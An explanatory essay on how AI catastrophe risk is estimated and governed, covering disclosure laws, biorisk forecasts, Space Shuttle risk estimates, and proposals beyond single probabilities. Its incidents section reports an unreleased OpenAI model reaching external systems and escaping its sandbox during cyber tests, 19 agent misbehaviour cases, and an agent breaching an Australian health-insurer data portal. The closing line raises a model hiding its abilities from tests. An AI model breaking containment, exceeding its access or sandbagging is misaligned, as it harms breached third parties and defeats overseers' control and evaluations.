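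### Disclosure rules in the US and the EU

According to TensorFeed, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and is strictest for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both laws.

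| | California | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | A published summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk | An estimate of the probability and severity of harm, which may be in words |
| Outside review | The developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Independent evaluators must take part, with some exceptions |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

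Neither the EU's rules nor California's law requires developers to publish a numerical probability. The EU's rules come closer, but they let developers describe risk in categories such as "low" and "moderate", and developers send the full report to regulators, not the public. The EU's rules also let developers go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search and find nobody suitable. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles California's law.

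California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses those a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is far smaller than the $500 million that a four-week delay might cost. The EU's maximum is 3% of a year's turnover, or about $2 billion for a company earning $16.8 billion a quarter. But a regulator would have to show that a judgement of "very low" was wrong, and a good-faith guess about an unprecedented event is hard to disprove.

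Outside review may therefore do more than fines. In its framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" consult outside experts. It went further in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, which announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, publication and work on OpenAI's premises. Outsiders who can see internal evidence will have some of a developer's knowledge without having to meet its sales targets. But they depend on the company for access, and an assessor who expects to lose it for being harsh has a reason to soften the report.

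### Experts and developers on biological risk in 2025

One episode allows a direct comparison between developers and outside forecasters. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median expert raised this to 1.5% when asked to suppose that AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, these rates imply a 3% and a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic.

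Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030. SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped design the test, then found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already reached it. The model scored about 44% on the full set of questions, while virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to fit their own specialities.

| Date in 2025 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| By February | Most surveyed experts | Models will match the top team after 2030 |
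| April | OpenAI, on o3 | Below its "High" threshold for biology, but on the cusp |
| May | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4 | Can't rule out a dangerous level of ability; adds stricter safeguards |
| July | OpenAI, on ChatGPT agent | No definitive proof, but treats the model as "High" and adds safeguards |

The experts expected the ability at least five years later than it arrived. It appeared within months of their forecasts, and may already have existed in a laboratory when they answered. The developers were tracking the same ability with unreleased models and private tests, and they acted before they had proof that their models were dangerous. For predicting timing, the developers' inside knowledge was clearly more useful than the experts' independence. Outsiders in the Institute's 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI progress on every benchmark that later resolved.

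The developers' decisions don't show that they judged the danger itself any better. OpenAI's threshold was about giving novices real help, not answering a virologist's questions, so o3's test result doesn't prove that the company should have acted in April. Neither developer published a probability of an epidemic, so nobody can compare their estimates with the experts' 1.5%.

It is also unclear whether the experts should still believe the 1.5%. They gave that figure assuming AI had reached an ability they thought was years away. When AI reached it early, they could conclude either that the world was five times as dangerous as they had thought, or that the test was easier than they had assumed and passing it was weaker evidence of danger. Taken at face value, the estimates still strongly supported safeguards. The experts thought that protections on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic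 DNA orders would together reduce the yearly risk to about 0.4%. Cutting the chance of at least 100,000 deaths by 1.1 percentage points saves at least 1,100 lives a year in expectation.

### OpenAI's agent incidents

Events can test a developer's claims about containment sooner than its claims about catastrophe. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI said that it ran models in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) with restricted outgoing connections by default. In August, it disclosed that an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to rewrite its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the model escaped its sandbox.

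OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the pause to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The danger in the Hugging Face incident came from a model that OpenAI was still testing, and the test itself gave the model the opportunity. This exposed a gap in the newer framework, which mainly covers released models and applies to internal use only "in some cases".

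By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). So the company published its framework at about the time its agents were breaking the kind of controls the framework described. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, Information Age reported in November. Anyone who judged OpenAI's assessment in July by the public record would have lacked most of the evidence.

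None of the published incidents seems to have come near 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, so they don't contradict a judgement that the risk of severe harm was low. They don't support it much either. If a fixed share of such incidents turns into severe harm, and 19 in a row do not, the share could still be as high as about 15%, because

0.85¹⁹ = 4.6%.

An outsider also needs to know how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, because 19 failures in a million tasks is a thousand times the rate of 19 in a billion. And OpenAI chose which cases to publish. A developer that monitors its agents closely and reports what it finds will seem worse than one that doesn't monitor them, so judging developers by their published incidents could penalize the more honest ones. California's law does little about this because it mostly requires reports of incidents that injure someone or reveal a materially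 higher risk of catastrophe, which often excludes breaches that hurt nobody.

### Estimates for the Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle is a rare case in which people inside one organisation gave very different probabilities for the same disaster and later events showed who was closer. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 274 years and expect to lose one.

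The shuttles flew 135 times before NASA retired them in 2011, and two were lost, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003.

| | Managers (1 in 100,000) | Engineers (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no loss in the 24 flights before Challenger's last | 99.98% | 79% |
| Expected losses in 135 flights | 0.00135 | 1.35 |
| Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights | About 1 in 1.1 million | 39% |

Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown safely 24 times. That record was only 1.3 times as likely under NASA managers' estimate of the risk as under the engineers' higher estimate, yet a manager could have cited it as proof of safety. AI developers who cite years without a catastrophe are relying on similarly weak evidence of the same kind.

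Feynman suggested two explanations for the NASA managers' low estimate of the risk. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the estimate because they had lost touch with their engineers. The second problem would be harder to fix, since penalties for lying don't correct sincere mistakes. At NASA the managers were less worried than the engineers, but if Samuel Marks is right, Anthropic's more senior employees are more worried than its junior ones.

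The engineers knew the hardware and were not trying to sell the programme, but they too were probably optimistic about the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA used three decades of experience to recalculate the risk of those flights and put it at about 1 in 10 per flight. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 8%.

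## Proposals to stop using a single probability

NASA's managers and engineers gave probabilities of losing a shuttle that differed by a factor of a thousand, and 135 flights showed that the engineers were closer. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so some researchers conclude that governments should ignore probability estimates of them. Others propose supplementing or replacing a single probability with a range or a measure of how strong the evidence is, or choosing policies that make sense whatever the risk turns out to be.

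### Three ways to justify an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for ignoring probability estimates of AI existential risk in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom because of them. They argue that a government owes people a reason they can examine, and that a probability isn't a reason. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence.

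They distinguish three kinds of estimate.

| Kind of estimate | What it rests on | Where it works | Problem with AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | How often similar events have happened | Car insurance | No past event is similar enough |
| Deductive | A reliable model of how the event comes about | Card games | Nobody has such a model of technology and politics |
| Subjective | The forecaster's judgement and past accuracy | Geopolitics | Nobody can check the judgement |

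Astronomers can make a well-founded estimate of the risk of an asteroid disaster, even though such a disaster would be unprecedented. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests.

Extrapolation works much less well without physics behind it. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tried it on a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a regular pattern across three orders of magnitude. Extending the pattern by another seven, to the whole human race, gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the steepness of the curve varied over the period, with its exponent moving between 1.5 and 3. Over seven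 orders of magnitude, those two exponents give answers that differ by a factor of

10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

Deaths caused by AI are too few to establish even a pattern like this one.

That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. In one survey that titotal cites, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates like those in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the written reasons from the tournament and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet to make its computers run faster.

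### Track records on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't justify trusting an unexplained estimate of a rare event, because nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates such events. In their thought experiment, forecaster F reports the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the true probabilities range evenly from zero to one, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that F gets the better score.

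The numbers are this large because F and G answer different questions, so luck affects the gap between their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, they would score the same on every event with a true probability above 1%, because their forecasts for those events agree. About 150,000 shared questions would then be enough under either score. Only the 1,500 or so questions about rarer events would affect the comparison, so an organiser could ask just those. Most people couldn't answer that many, but AI models could.

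The more serious objection is that a forecaster who did well on 1,500 questions about dam bursts and coups might still be bad at forecasting human extinction from AI. The 2022 tournament gives this objection some support, since participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their long-run estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules raise estimates, but they overstate the effect. They say that someone who is unsure should report the higher end of their range, because the logarithmic score penalizes a mistaken 0% so heavily. However, someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%. That is about 50 times the lower figure, but it is also the fair price for a bet. Under the Brier score, someone with only a vague sense that a risk is small has more reason to round down.

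### Two base rates for AI

Inductive estimates depend on the choice of reference class, as two examples from *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Alexander, 2023) show. People have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0%. But sapient species have produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*, and the successor replaced its predecessor every time, which gives a base rate of about 100%.

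A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, turns k events in n cases into a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2):

| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1/102 = 1% |
| More intelligent successors | 12 | 12 | 13/14 = 93% |

Both comparisons are weak. Almost none of the hundred inventions could make plans, and *Homo habilis* didn't create *Homo erectus*. Giving the second class a weight of 10% produces a risk estimate of about 10%, and lowering the weight to 1% produces about 2%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of weight, which no data can settle. Alexander reports that people on the forum LessWrong call this argument "reference class tennis" and think the best response is not to take part.

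Narayanan and Kapoor concede that ordinary forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree. Car insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they compare a customer with. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability depends on someone's choice of what to compare. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they classed her with women who carry a particular gene mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently would have given her a different number.

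Höltgen considers a probability useful if it is calibrated over a set of events that matter equally to the person using it. A hospital that treats a thousand women, each given an 87% probability of cancer, can plan well if about 870 of them would develop it, even though it can't tell which. Human extinction doesn't belong to such a set, because it can happen only once and no other event has the same stakes. Expected-value calculations are usually defended on the grounds that they give good results over many similar decisions, so that defence doesn't apply to extinction. A probability of extinction can still express what someone believes, but it lacks the practical guarantee that makes insurers' probabilities useful.

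### Ten quiet years

Another way to get a base rate is to count the years in which AI has not caused a catastrophe. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of ten years in a row without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. If it is 0.1% a year, the chance is 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore barely help to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

| Years without a catastrophe | Chance if the yearly risk is 1% | Chance if it is 0.1% | Factor in favour of 0.1% |
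|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 1.09 |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 15 |

Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would give the lower one a probability of only 52% after ten years without the event. The four years since ChatGPT's release would change their estimate even less.

The table also assumes that the risk stays the same each year. If the danger comes only from systems more capable than today's, people who expect a catastrophe later and people who expect none both predict no catastrophe yet, so the lack of one so far doesn't favor either view. It is evidence against predictions that one would have happened by now.

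### Policy without a stated number

Governments that ignore the probabilities still have to decide what to do. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody could foresee the effects of printing when it began, that nobody can foresee AI's either, and that society should "take the plunge". Alexander replied that having no idea what will happen doesn't mean things will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching Earth, nobody would feel safe just because there was no base rate for alien ships.

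His own rule for total uncertainty, a probability of 50%, also has problems. It can't apply to extinction by AI, by pandemic and by asteroid at once, because only one of them can come first and the three probabilities would add up to 150%. Even a guess meant to be humble can be far off. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and humbly puts the chance of a huge Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years at 5%. That is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000.

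Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk is negligible. They also say governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. An early commenter on the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. This is a fair criticism, since uncertainty is no better a reason to reject restrictions than to impose them.

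Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends some policies that would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, such as promoting competition and open model releases. It advises pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. This advice makes sense only to someone who thinks uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, at least in the near future, so it assumes a low probability without stating it.

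In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that people should state such assumptions so that others can check them. Hickman worked for Metaculus, which has an interest in people using forecasts. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine by the end of 2022. Their estimate reached 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. Although nobody will be able to compare estimates of extinction risk with the outcome, as anyone can now do with the Ukraine forecasts, people can still check those estimates for consistency.

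Hickman's own example shows how useful that is. A sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, expects a severe AI-assisted cyberattack with a probability of 1%, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures can't all be right, because that scenario alone contributes

1% × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000,

which is ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had called the risk "tiny" and the attack "unlikely", nobody could have found the mistake.

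Narayanan and Kapoor answer the demand for symmetry with a political argument. They hold that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom, and that the state shouldn't impose limits based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They have kept to this position. Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces their newer essay on the downsides of extraordinary intervention. The blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its objection to rules "based on anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones". The principle works well for harms that society can survive and learn from, but for extinction it would rule out acting until it was too late. People who reject AI development can't opt out of its risks either.

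Another reader of the 2024 essay argued that a probability of catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it, which is a problem for both sides. If everyone expects engineers to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk is almost zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. For asteroids, forecasters can instead estimate the risk if nobody acts. No such baseline exists for AI, because developers already work on controlling their models as part of making a useful product. Two forecasters may therefore give different numbers because one expects stricter rules than the other.

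### A die with three hidden faces

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes using more than one number to describe the risk. He argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. He illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

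| Question about the next roll | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? | One face certainly has one | 1/6 = 17% |
| How plausible is a star? | Only two faces certainly don't | 4/6 = 67% |
| How likely is a star? | One of the three visible faces has one | 1/3 = 33% |

Lohn calls the first answer Belief and the second Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. The gap between them, 50 percentage points here, measures ignorance. If someone revealed the hidden faces, Belief, Plausibility and probability would all be equal.

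An expert's view of AI catastrophe can then be written as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn recovers an ordinary probability by leaving out the ignorance:

p = C / (C + N).

Very different views can therefore give the same probability. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] knows everything relevant and thinks the chance is one in four. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing, and the probability is again

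0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 25%.

A government might respond to the first expert with precautions and to the second with research. The members of the Forecasting Research Institute's "concerned" group, who gave 25%, could have meant it in either expert's sense.

However, the formula gives a probability of 100% when an expert is mostly ignorant but has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, as in [0.25, 0, 0.75]. A footnote in the brief describes ignorance as equivalent to a prior probability of 50%. One natural way to apply this would be to split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would give 62.5% in this example.

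| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | C / (C + N) | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |
| The die, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |

Lohn uses the triplets to reinterpret the 250-fold gap between the concerned group's 25% and the sceptics' 0.1%. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], both groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe and would disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn acknowledges that this is only a mathematical possibility. The groups' arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too, since the concerned members were impressed by how more intelligent species had driven others to extinction.

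### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose Expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and Expert B is 20% certain. Before combining their views, an analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or belief that no catastrophe will happen. The analyst could also treat each expert as 30% reliable, which means multiplying the weights on catastrophe and no catastrophe by 0.3 and assigning the rest to ignorance.

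Lohn describes three ways to combine the results. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both multiply the experts' numbers. If neither expert admits any ignorance, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so Belief becomes 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%. The third method, logarithmic pooling, takes a kind of average. The table gives Belief and then Plausibility. (Lohn works out the pooled result only for the last row, and the other two follow from the same formula.)

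| What the analyst assumes | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 32%, 100% | 32%, 100% | 17%, 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2%, 4.2% | 3%, 32% | 17%, 17% |
| As above, with 30% reliability | 7.8%, 58% | 7.6%, 59% | 5.2%, 75% |

The same two experts can produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on the analyst's choices. The first two rules suit experts with independent evidence, while pooling suits experts who interpret the same evidence differently. Most AI risk experts have read the same papers, so pooling is usually the better choice.

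Dempster's rule can also give absurd answers when experts disagree strongly. Suppose one expert is 99% sure the next AI disaster will be a cyberattack, another is 99% sure it will be an epidemic, and each gives the remaining 1% to a weapons accident. The accident is the only outcome both consider possible, so the rule gives it a probability of 100%. Lohn admits that these methods can lead to paradoxes and that no single one is always best.

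He also acknowledges that asking for Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt "to quantify the unknowable". The answers may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice at calibrating. His main aim is clearer communication, and he suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability but add two questions about the strength of the evidence for and against. These questions seem worth asking even if nobody uses the rest of the mathematics. The risk is that a Plausibility of 99.7% sounds frightening when it mostly measures ignorance. The claim that AI will cure every disease would also have a high Plausibility for the same reason.

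### A decision needs weights

Bayesians, who treat all uncertainty as probability, reply that the extra numbers don't help when somebody has to choose. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that costs $100 billion. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is above 1%. With a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, the government can't tell whether it is. But whether or not the government buys the safeguard, it will be acting as if the probability were on one side of 1%.

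*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) formalises the problem of choosing between options using a set of probabilities. One option ranks above another only if it does better under every probability in the set. If neither does, the decision-maker needs a further rule to choose between them. A rule that gives each probability a fixed weight is equivalent to using their weighted average as a single probability.

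A cautious rule based only on the worst case is an exception. Someone who follows it with a range of 0.1% to 10% won't pay $1 for a ticket that pays $100 in a disaster, since at 0.1% the ticket is worth only 10 cents. They won't sell the ticket for $1 either, since at 10% they would expect to pay out $10. Nobody with a single probability would refuse both trades, except perhaps to avoid the trouble, so the Bayesian reply isn't quite a proof. But a government must either adopt the safeguard or go without it, and the cautious rule then gives the same answer as a probability of 10%.

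### Rewarding an honest range

Ranges are also hard to score. As in Cooke's method, forecasters need a reward for giving narrow ranges, since "between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong. Belief and Plausibility have the same problem. If someone gave the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] to each of a thousand events, anything from 1 to 997 disasters would fit.

Singh and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can give forecasters a strict incentive to report their ranges honestly. Suppose one forecaster believes the chance is between 1% and 5%, and another believes it is exactly 1%. For the first to be sure that honesty is best, the range must have an expected score at least as good as any other report's under every probability in it, including 1%. For the second, the single figure must have an expected score at least as good as the range's at 1%. The two reports must therefore have the same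 expected score at 1%. Extending this argument to every possible report leaves only rules that give every forecast the same score, so forecasters gain nothing by being honest.

Their solution is to add chance. In a simple version, the organiser waits for the forecaster to report a range, draws a random number λ between 0 and 1, and applies the Brier score to

λ × lower end + (1 − λ) × upper end.

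If the forecaster weighs their own beliefs in the same way, only the honest range gives the best expected score for every λ. Someone who believes 1% to 5% but reports 0% to 6% would do no worse if λ were one half, since both ranges then give 3%, but worse for every other value. This works only for questions that resolve, so it doesn't help with extinction.

### Policies that work across many estimates

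Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, recommends testing each policy against many possible futures instead of searching for better predictions. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) reports that its researchers use the method for water supplies, energy and coastal protection, where the people involved often disagree about the probabilities. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on LessWrong, proposes applying the method to AI by generating thousands of scenarios and looking for policies that do well in almost all of them.

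In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Safeguards cost 2 and halve the risk, while halting development costs 30 and cuts the risk by 90%. The table gives each policy's expected total cost under three estimates of the risk. A policy's regret is how much more it costs than the best policy for the same estimate.

| Policy | Risk is 0.01% | Risk is 1% | Risk is 10% | Largest regret |
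|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| Safeguards | 2.1 | 7 | 52 | 12 |
| Halt development | 30 | 31 | 40 | 30 |

Safeguards are the robust choice because they are never much worse than the best option. People whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand could all accept them. *AI as Normal Technology* describes similar "no regret" policies, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring reports of AI incidents and funding research on risk.

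The disagreement remains, however, because someone has to choose the range. Halting development would have the smallest maximum regret once the upper end passed about 14.5%, which is lower than the concerned group's 25%. An analyst who favours a halt can include a frightening scenario, one who opposes it can leave the scenario out, and no scoring rule penalizes either. A single probability also needn't be precise to be useful here. With these costs, doing nothing is best below 0.4%, safeguards are best between 0.4% and 7%, and a halt is best above that.

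### Warning signs agreed in advance

People who disagree about the risk can sometimes agree on what evidence would change their estimates. As a hypothetical example, suppose they agree that a warning sign would appear before 80% of AI catastrophes and in 5% of futures without a catastrophe. If the sign appeared, each person could use Bayes' rule to revise their original probability.

| Starting estimate | If the sign appears | If it doesn't |
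|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |

The two people still disagree widely after the sign appears. But if a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 1%, both would now support it, so they could commit in advance to taking it if the sign appears. Real signs may be much weaker than this one. In the adversarial collaboration, the best near-term question would have narrowed the gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point out of 25.

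Forecasts of warning signs are the easiest of these alternatives to reward. For example, whether an AI model will pass a certain test by next December is an ordinary forecasting question that resolves soon, so a proper scoring rule works. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of this kind and accept that predicting AI milestones well shows a relevant skill.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a question's wording can easily spoil the result. When they wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which they thought too narrow to matter much for policy. If a warning sign would require a developer to stop work, the developer has a reason to argue that the sign hasn't appeared. An independent judge, chosen before anyone knows the result, would help, but the judge could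 still be misled if the sign depends on a test of the model's abilities and the model conceals them.
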